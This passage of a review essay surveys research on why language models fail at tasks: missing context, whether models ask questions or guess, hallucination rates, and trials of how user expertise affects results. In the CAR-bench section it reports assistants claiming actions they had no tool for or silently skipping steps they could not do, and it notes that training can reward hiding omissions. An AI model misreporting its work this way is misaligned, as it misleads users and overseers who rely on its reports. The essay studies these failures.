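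The checks rarely required anything that nobody could have known to include. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it analysed to the task or the material. Most were stated explicitly, and only 0.4% had no basis in either. Twelve existing methods for making better use of the material brought limited gains over giving it all to the model.

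CL-bench is harder than most office work in some respects. Some of its material is designed to contradict what models learned in training, and about half of its tasks depend on earlier ones in the same conversation. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so the results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### When more context makes answers worse

Adding information can also make a model's answers worse. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in fewer than 5% of its answers.

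Some requirements conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim and following other formatting rules. But performance also fell on many requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

Leaving out requirements that the model would meet anyway often helps. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best subset of the 19 requirements to state. Stating only the subset it found improved Llama 3.3 70B's average performance on all 19 by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The best subset depends on the model, so it may change when the model is updated.

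Long inputs can be a problem even when the task is simple. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew. Dou and colleagues saw the same trend in late-2025 models on CL-bench, although its longer material may also have been more difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most, by more than 20% from the shortest inputs to the longest.

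A few extra words are usually harmless. The irrelevant clause about the couch's cover in CORE-100 had almost no effect, whereas Jo's template stopped working reliably inside more than 60 lines of other instructions. The content of the extra text probably matters as much as its length, because a model may build on a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation but is unlikely to build on an irrelevant detail like the colour of a couch.

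### Whether missing context explains most failures

A programmer who has worked on a problem for months knows the goal, which approaches failed and why. A model that starts with a two-sentence request has none of this information. This gap may be the main reason models fail, in which case a model given everything relevant would do about as well as the programmer, or better. But writing it all down often takes longer than doing the job by hand.

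The argument also applies to models that work on their own. If a model performs badly without context, it will also be bad at gathering context, because it has to know something about the problem to recognise which facts matter. If an agent chooses the wrong files or the wrong goal at the start, it builds everything else on that choice. So people would get the best results by explaining the task at length and leading the model through fixed stages, instead of letting it decide what to do.

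Even an empty, superficial answer could be sensible for a different reader. At first, the model has no way to determine whether it is writing for a specialist who will check each step or for someone who would be satisfied with a confident summary. Specialists give it some evidence when they write like specialists.

The first part is right about requests like the accountant's. It also fits CORE-100, where stating the deciding condition raised every model's score to at least 95%, and CL-bench, which was practically impossible to solve without its documents.

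But models fail many tasks even when they have all the information they need. The neon sign question, the tangled ropes in ActiveVision and the riddles with the trick removed all leave nothing out. On CL-bench, even the best model failed more than three quarters of the tasks, although it was given all the necessary material. When Laban's simulated user restated every fact at the end, GPT-4o still did much worse than it did with the same facts in a fresh conversation. These tests may be artificial and chosen because models fail them, and people at work may leave things out more often. However, nobody has counted how many everyday failures come from missing facts and how many from facts that the model overlooked.

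This explanation can also become impossible to refute, because after any failure someone can say that the model needed more context, just as they can say that the task was outside its training data. The claim becomes testable if the user names the missing fact in advance, adds it, and compares the result with adding an irrelevant fact of the same length. CORE-100 did this and found that the relevant fact accounted for the improvement. For the ActiveVision pictures, it is hard to think of a fact that would help without giving away the answer.

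The second part, about gathering context, is logically weaker. A model doesn't need to understand a problem fully to start learning about it. It can open the firm's accounts because it suspects they might be useful, and the first page may show which file to open next. Early mistakes could compound, or later evidence could correct them. Laban's conversations are evidence that mistakes compound, since models held on to assumptions after the facts had contradicted them. However, those models were only given facts by a simulated user, so the experiment can't show how well a model finds facts when it can ask questions or search for itself.

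## Whether models ask for or find the information they lack

A model that receives the accountant's request for first-quarter sales can ask which months the accountant means, or check the firm's accounts, instead of guessing. If it can do neither, it can say that it doesn't know. But it will do these things only if it notices that something is missing and judges that it matters. A model that never considers that the fiscal year might start in April won't ask about it, even if it asks good questions in other cases.

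### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so a good assistant doesn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading of a request, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question. Asking is cheaper than guessing when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose it takes the accountant one minute to answer a question and ten minutes to deal with a table for the wrong months. If 80% of people who make this request want January to March, guessing wastes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, twice as long as asking takes. The remark about the auditors raised the probability of April to June to 0.69. That changes the best guess, but the new guess is wrong 31% of the time and wastes 3.1 minutes on average, so this useful clue makes asking more worthwhile. The second clue raised the probability to 0.95, which cuts the average waste to half a minute,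 so the model should make the table without asking.

Looking the answer up may take even less time. If opening the accounts takes 0.1 minutes and gives the answer seven times in ten, then looking first and asking only when that fails takes 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 minutes on average.

High stakes can justify a question even when the model is almost sure. If a wrong table would waste five hours, a 1% risk of one wastes three minutes on average, so a question that takes less time than that is worth asking. But a request might leave 20 small details open, each with a 2% risk of a wrong guess that takes ten minutes to fix. Each guess then wastes only 0.2 minutes on average, so the model should ask about none of them. If the risks are independent, about a third of its tables will still have something wrong.

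### An assistant that acts too early

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested these decisions with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools, for jobs such as navigation, charging, climate control and email, and must follow 19 rules. Another language model plays the driver. The benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 50 disambiguation tasks that leave something open, and 90 tasks from which the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data that the job requires.

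In one disambiguation task, a driver wants to go to Paris and there are several routes. The assistant should check the driver's stored preferences and, if they include always taking the fastest route, choose that one. Otherwise, it should ask. It fails if it picks a route too soon or asks for something it could have looked up. When a tool it needs is missing, the assistant succeeds only if it says it can't do the task.

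The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three tries (pass@3) and in all three (pass^3). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the later CAR-bench leaderboard.

| | Disambiguation, pass@3 | Disambiguation, pass^3 | Missing tools or data, pass@3 | Missing tools or data, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 36% | 82% | 60% |
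| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 42% | 81% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 38% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 46% | 71% | 48% |

GPT-5 solved 36% of the disambiguation tasks every time, 32% only sometimes and 32% never. There are only 50 tasks, so each one accounts for two percentage points and the differences between the newer models mean little. The simulated driver also made mistakes, and over five tries these were the only reason GPT-5 fell short of a perfect record on four tasks.

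Kirmayr and colleagues found that about 90% of the GPT-5 disambiguation failures they analysed came from acting too early. The model acted on its best guess, or questioned the driver, before checking the information available from the car's own systems. It made similar mistakes on ordinary tasks, such as choosing the fastest route without presenting the alternatives, even though a rule required it to present them. It followed the same rules on other attempts, so it was evidently able to follow them, but not reliably.

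The failures with missing tools are more worrying. GPT-4.1 often reported doing things it had no tool to do. GPT-5 did this less, but it tended not to mention a step it couldn't carry out, such as the weather check required before opening the sunroof. A driver would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

Later models still seem to act too early. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved 39.3% of the disambiguation tasks on all three tries, hardly more than GPT-5, though the set of tasks may have changed slightly. In one task, a driver on a dark road asked for the headlights, and GPT-5.5 switched on the low beams, which were already on. Checking the lights first would have shown that the driver probably meant the high beams.

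Written advice improved the models' results. In the TRACE system, a language model compares successful and failed attempts to write short guides, such as one on exterior lights, and the assistant picks the relevant guides at each turn. With the guides, GPT-5.5 did check the lights, and its score rose from 39.3% to 94.6%. The guides were developed on those same tasks, so a test on 30 hidden tasks of all types is fairer. On those, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^3 rose from 50% to 70%, a difference of about six tasks, while its token use rose by 72%. The guides did not change the models' weights, so the models must already have been able to do much of what the tasks required.

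### Choosing a question

Asking helps little if the model asks the wrong question. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems with a missing fact and scored whether they picked the question that would supply it. The reasoning model o1-preview was right 98% and 91% of the time on two sets of grade-school maths problems, but only 50% on logic problems and 42% on planning problems. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did almost as well on the maths (97% and 87%) but much worse on logic (27%) and planning (24%). Reasoning training probably helped, although the two models may differ in other ways. The calculation in a maths problem stops where the number is missing, whereas a logic problem requires the model to work out which of several unknown facts would settle the answer.

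Late-2026 models ask useful questions about much larger jobs when someone tells them to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 programming tasks from real commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some files. It must ask a simulated client about critical details, and then write the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test. Li and colleagues also ran two of the models without a client and with the complete requirements:

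| Tasks solved | No client to ask | After asking the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, solving 67% after asking.

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 tasks when it had no client and 25 when it had all the requirements, so missing facts explain roughly 69 of its failures on this kind of work. This strongly supports the missing-context argument, but the number is probably higher than it would be in ordinary office work, because the tests also depend on details that even an excellent programmer might not guess, such as the exact format of the software's output.

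By asking questions, the agents solved 43 of those 69 tasks. They may have failed some of the rest because they never asked about a requirement, and others because they misunderstood the reply. Li and colleagues quizzed the agents before any code was written. Depending on the model, the agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

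### Whether agents ask without being told to

Agents ask much less when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 computer tasks in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a restriction was vague or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked one, Huang and colleagues estimated what an answer would have achieved by replacing that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

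| What was missing | Finished the task | Finished it within all restrictions | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A restriction | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimated gain of 3.2 points in the last row is more informative than the zero beside it, since no agent can obey a rule that nobody has told it. Agents succeed about three quarters of the time with complete information, so this gain implies that they asked in only about one run in 25 when a restriction was missing. The same rough calculation implies that they asked in about a third of the runs when the goal was missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can carry on without knowing about a restriction.

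The harness also affected how often agents asked. With the same five models, and averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. If a model never asks anything, the software around it may therefore be the cause.

Asking more questions isn't enough. *CONTRA* (2026) points out that coding agents may ask about things that the requirements already state or that are irrelevant to the task. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. A question doesn't help if all its answers lead to the same program, because *L* in the formula above is then zero. With the same underlying model, the method asked more of the questions that mattered than the coding harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands.

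### When the right response is not to answer

Some questions can't be answered because they rest on a false premise or because nobody knows the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, along with underspecified and outdated ones, from 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at this on average, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science, the fields that this training concentrates on.

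Two months later, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. This resembles the car wash results, in which a model could register the hidden constraint without using it.

More recent evidence on reasoning is mixed. Kirmayr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning. On the tasks with missing tools or data, reasoning raised its pass^3 from 32% to 41%. On the disambiguation tasks, it raised pass@3 from 34% to 52%, but pass^3 stayed at 22%. So reasoning helped the model find the right approach occasionally there, but not reliably. This doesn't contradict AbstentionBench, because AbstentionBench measured the effect of reasoning training, and switching reasoning off doesn't change a model's training.

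### How often leading models guess

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from many fields, 3,000 of them according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model can answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

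wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so it measures what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), both at maximum effort.

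A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate and still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 22 / 32, or 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right about 59% of the time and wrong less than 5% of the time. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it knows more, but Gemini 4 Carbon would probably be better for someone who can't check.

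"Guess" is a loose term for what the rate counts, because the formula doesn't distinguish wrong answers that are actual guesses from false beliefs that the model had no reason to doubt. The questions also test knowledge of the world, not of the user. A model that readily answers "I don't know" when asked for an obscure date might still assume that the accountant's year starts in January, because nothing in the request indicates that information is missing.

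How often models guess can change quickly from one release to the next. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate of guessing fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a large drop between consecutive versions suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

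### Why training may favour an immediate answer

An automatic checker that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else encourages guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. If a wrong answer loses three points, *p* has to be above 75% for the average to be positive. So a company can influence how readily a model guesses by changing the penalty for wrong answers in training.

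A checker that expects a final answer also gives a clarifying question no points, even when a good colleague would ask the same thing. Human raters may also favor answers over questions. A rater who compares a finished table with a question in reply to the accountant's request may prefer the table, not knowing that it covers the wrong months. Kirmayr and colleagues blame incentives like these for some of the fabrication they saw, since a model is rewarded for hiding an omission that the rater doesn't notice.

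The obvious remedy is to reward the result of the whole conversation instead of the next reply. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply, so it can reward a question for leading to a better answer. Li et al. (2026) also addressed the problem by rewarding models for holding back until they could answer.

Rewarding a model for asking questions can teach it to ask too many, because a simulated user never gets tired of them. Extra questions waste a real user's effort, and the replies can fill the context with irrelevant material. To avoid this, *Asking What Matters* (2026) first calculated how much each category of information contributes to success on 700 underspecified software tasks, averaged over the different combinations of other information the agent might have. The training then rewards questions that matter for success and that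 the user can answer.

### What an agent can look up and what only the user knows

Agents can repair many omissions by looking before they act, whether in the firm's accounts or at the status of the car's lights.

But searching often fails when the agent can't tell which source is the right one. When Huang and colleagues made the context vague or removed it, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete information, an increase of over 60%. Their success rate still fell from 76.5% to 27.8% with vague context and 19.4% with missing context. They probably spent many of the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. In a task about a sales report, for example, only the complete version names the authoritative source. The researchers had planted decoy tools, which made the search harder, but real firms also keep old copies and conflicting spreadsheets. If nobody has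 written down which one the sales director trusts, an agent can read all of them without finding out.

Other facts can't be looked up because the user hasn't settled them yet. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the original Upwork conversation and the rest came up later. Some clients may have been slow to mention them, while others may not have known what they wanted until they saw something they didn't like. The simulated client in SWE-Clar knows every requirement from the start, so the test can't capture clients working out what they want. A question can't bring out a preference the client hasn't formed, so a quick draft for the client to object to may be more useful than another question.

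## What knowledgeable users add, and trials that measure it

A client often needs knowledge of the field to notice what is wrong with a draft, but that knowledge can also help much earlier. An accountant who asks for revenue "on an accruals basis" uses the field's terms to tell the model to count revenue when the firm earns it, not when the money arrives. The accountant can also supply facts, such as that the fiscal year starts in April. The accountant may then choose the next step, such as comparing the table with the ledger, and may reject a total that is too high because it includes sales tax.

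Someone else can make some of these contributions for the user. A manager can write the request in the right terms and attach the facts, so a beginner only has to paste the request into a chatbot. Choosing the next step or catching a mistake for the beginner is much harder, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write.

### Terence Tao's conversation about the Jacobian conjecture

The mathematician Terence Tao made all four contributions in a 2026 conversation with ChatGPT about a newly discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map that takes (*x*,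 *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and subtracting *x*² undoes it. A counterexample is a polynomial map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

Goedecke (2026), a programmer who uses the same models, analysed the conversation in *LLMs reward expertise*. Tao wrote short messages that responded only to the gist of each reply. The replies were much more concise than those Goedecke gets when he asks GPT-5.6 Sol about mathematics. Goedecke thinks Tao's way of writing signals expertise, so the model answers as it would answer a mathematician. This fits the earlier account of how a model infers what the user means.

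Tao also supplied several ideas of his own and almost never followed the model's suggestions about what to do next. When a reply looked wrong, he questioned it without flatly contradicting it, for instance by saying that something looked "more complex than I was hoping for". Such a remark gives the model a reason to recheck its answer but leaves open the possibility that the answer was right.

Goedecke argues that copying these habits wouldn't be enough. Anyone can complain that a formula is complicated, but it takes a mathematician to suspect that a simpler one exists. He notices the same thing in his own job, where knowing the code lets him ask whether the software already does something.

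The conversation illustrates the four contributions well but is weak evidence of how much each one matters. Nobody repeated it with a less knowledgeable user, or with Tao following the model's suggestions. The replies may have been short because Tao's questions were narrow.

### Expertise in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more conversations, with about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more domain expertise users brought, the more work Claude did per instruction.

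Expert instructions may let the agent get further before it needs help. But experts may also bring larger and better-defined jobs, or be more willing to let the agent continue alone. The amount of work per instruction is also a poor measure of quality, since a beginner who pastes in a whole assignment can get a lot of work from one message.

Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers would tend to go together even if the wording of the prompt made no difference, because a hard question usually needs technical language in both the question and the answer. To test whether expert wording improves the answer, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change only the advice in the prompt.

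### The same tasks with different advice

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, ran such an experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra on 40 tasks. In each task, the model has to convince a checking program of a claim by exchanging several messages with it. In one task, the claim is that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The program secretly picks one of the networks, renames its points at random and asks the model which one it was. A capable enough model can always tell if the structures are different. If they are the same, it can only guess, and over enough rounds it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once.

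The researchers wrote advice at three levels. The "engineer" advice gave practical tips, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final submission. The "student" advice named a general approach. For the network task, this was to look for an invariant, a property that doesn't change when the points are renamed. The "expert" advice explained how the particular puzzle was built and gave a strategy for solving it, including which local structure to recover and which odd-or-even calculation to do.

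| Advice | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Engineer | 14 |
| Student | 9 |
| Expert | 22 |

The student's advice had an effect that the score doesn't show. With it, the model used an inadequate method on 18 tasks instead of 24, but the number of tasks on which it had broadly the right approach and still failed rose from 7 to 13. The student's naming the right idea was not enough for the model to carry it out.

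With the expert's advice, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved an average of 21 of these tasks without advice. This is strong evidence that specific knowledge can substitute for a better model on some tasks. But the result probably overstates what an ordinary expert could add, because the advice revealed the structure of the puzzles, which Shu and colleagues had deliberately hidden and a real mathematician would first have to discover.

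Telling a model to behave like an expert helps much less. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which introduces 503 instruction files describing how scientists and engineers work, reviews mixed results from earlier research. Files of standing instructions didn't improve coding success in general, while detailed expert descriptions written for a particular question improved answers, at least as judged by other models. The difference resembles the one between the student's and the expert's advice, and it fits Jo's finding that an "expert adviser" role didn't help with the car wash question.

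### People asking for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people question the models, rather than researchers as in the experiments on prompts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

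Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right response in an average of 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

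In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations. So roughly 26 percentage points of the models' advantage were lost before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least 34 more were lost between its suggestion and the person's final answer.

Incomplete requests explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In nine of these, the person never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

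The second loss occurs when people try to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were right, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers. The odds that a condition was right were therefore about 0.52 (0.34 / 0.66) among the suggestions and about 0.63 (0.387 / 0.613) in the final answers. If every condition in the final answers came from the models, people were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a right suggestion as a wrong one. Someone ten times as likely to keep a right one would have given final answers that were about 84% right.

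The trial used 2024 models, so newer ones might do better, though Laban's tests suggest that conversations still lower the scores of models from GPT-5 onward. The trial also casts some doubt on tests in which a model plays the user, such as SWE-Clar. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants got better results, which were only weakly related to those of real people.

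Better answers don't help much if users can't recognise or apply them. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people two assistants based on GPT-4 for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. One assistant had access to the software's documentation and suggested better prompts. Its instructions were more accurate, but the participants didn't notice the difference. They often followed wrong instructions exactly and completed few of the tasks.

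Medical knowledge isn't always enough either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The ability to reject output helps only when the user's judgment on that point is better than the model's, because otherwise the user may reject a correct answer.

### Biology novices at the keyboard and in the laboratory

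*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks such as growing cells. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They all had the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

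Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Some other results suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

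The models were least useful where they gave wrong answers that beginners couldn't spot. One task required specific DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right materials about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Beginners gained much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models more than tripled their accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%, though they still got most of the answers wrong. In these tests the question is already written down and the model can contribute directly to the answer, whereas in the laboratory the beginner also has to work out what to ask, recognise the right equipment and handle it properly.

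### Trials in which beginners gain most

In many office trials, unlike the medical one, the weakest workers gained most. In the 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that below-average consultants improved by 43% with GPT-4 and above-average consultants by 17%. However, on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

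*Who the Agent Rewards* describes a similar pattern in customer support, where the most experienced agents hardly improved. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned from the best agents and passed on their methods to everyone else.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial of whether this extends to unfamiliar work. In the trial, 573 consultants at the same firm, most of whom said they had no coding experience, worked on data-science tasks. Half could use GPT-4 and had a short training session on it. The others had a session on resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions.

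GPT-4 raised scores by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. On coding and statistics, some existing coding skill was enough for consultants using GPT-4 to match professional data scientists working without it, but this was not the case on prediction.

The consultants who had used ChatGPT didn't seem to have learned the skills themselves. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than those who hadn't used it. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve and more often overestimated it, possibly because they had succeeded with it earlier.

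Brosch, Langer and colleagues, in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, provide some of the strongest evidence that AI can make up for missing training. They randomly gave ChatGPT Pro accounts to some of 673 final-year German IT apprentices. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two that normally require more advanced training in software or network engineering. ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the advanced tasks and by 44 points on the curriculum task.

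With ChatGPT, beginners did far better at work they had not been trained to do, but they gained even more where they had some training. ChatGPT also made apprentices more likely to attempt the tasks that people found hardest without it, which accounts for part of the average gain. Even among apprentices who submitted an answer, those with ChatGPT scored higher.

The comparison group had no internet access, as in the apprentices' real exams, so a search engine alone might have produced some of the gain. Both groups in the biology trial had internet access, which makes that trial's small effect less surprising.

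Unlike the consultants, the apprentices showed no sign that their better results came with weaker understanding. They answered questions about each task immediately afterwards, without ChatGPT, and on several tasks those who had used it did better. Brosch and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which software engineers who delegated their coding entirely to AI learned less. But the apprentices were tested only on immediate comprehension, so the results don't show whether they could do similar work a month later.

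AI doesn't always close the gap between people who know a subject and people who don't. *Harvard Study* describes an experiment in which 78 employees of the trading firm IG Group wrote articles about investments. They included marketing specialists, technology specialists, and web analysts, who did such work daily. AI cut the writing time by 75%, but the people who knew the subject still wrote better articles.

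### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) measured how well lawyers worked with AI, and how well they worked without it after three months of use. They randomly gave two thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI writing tool from Google. The lawyers drafted parts of a patent from an inventor's notes after about 10 days and again after about 90. They then corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

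The tool improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations in the first test and 0.38 in the second (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The first gain is equivalent to rising about ten places in a ranking of a hundred lawyers. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years of experience, gained the most, according to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). According to the same summary, the tool's features changed several times during the trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became its standard chat model.

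The pattern was different when everyone worked without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who hadn't, while juniors showed no average gain. In the correction task, lawyers had to find mistakes such as unnecessary uses of "must" or "essential", which can narrow what a patent protects. This is close to what a user has to do with a model's output. Autor calls AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

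The result for juniors is much less certain than this phrase implies. Only 24 juniors completed the correction task, seven of them in the group without AI. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of about one, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 0.9 in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors'. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low ones, so the tool may have helped some of them and harmed others. But with only 17 people, a few unusual results could produce the same pattern.

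Nearly a third of the lawyers didn't finish the trial, though the share was similar in both groups. Google paid for the study, ran it, built the tool and employed all of Autor's co-authors. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much Google's involvement could have influenced the results.

### Errors that experts also miss

Experience might help lawyers reject wrong output, but *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that experience doesn't guarantee this. The researchers watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists work with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute.

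The agent's usual solution was circular. Suppose it labels everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict that label from the number of meetings. The model will be right more than 90% of the time, but it has only learned the agent's rule and can't predict who will leave. This mistake is called label leakage. An expert should be suspicious of the high accuracy, which a beginner may take as proof of success.

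Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had label leakage in their work and did not notice it. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were expert data scientists. Domain knowledge made it possible to notice the mistake, but four of the six experts still missed it, compared with seven of the nine novices.

How people worked also seems to have mattered. Experts more often explored the data first, divided the work into steps and told the agent which method to use. Novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and checked the result superficially. On questions about the work they had just done, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who handed everything to several agents and ran out of time to review the result.

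The participants who understood their work best had worked carefully and completed only 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two novice designers handed in complete notebooks but couldn't answer any of the questions about them. The careful experts might have finished with more time, and the original assignment allowed several days. The study had only 20 participants, who reported their own expertise, so these figures are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

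The participants then reviewed another analysis without AI. It described near-zero correlations as a negative relationship. None of the 20 people noticed, although the numbers were on the page, but 70% objected to a questionable choice that the text stated openly. People may therefore overlook an error they could easily confirm because nothing prompts them to compare the claim with the numbers.

### When AI replaces expertise and when it needs it

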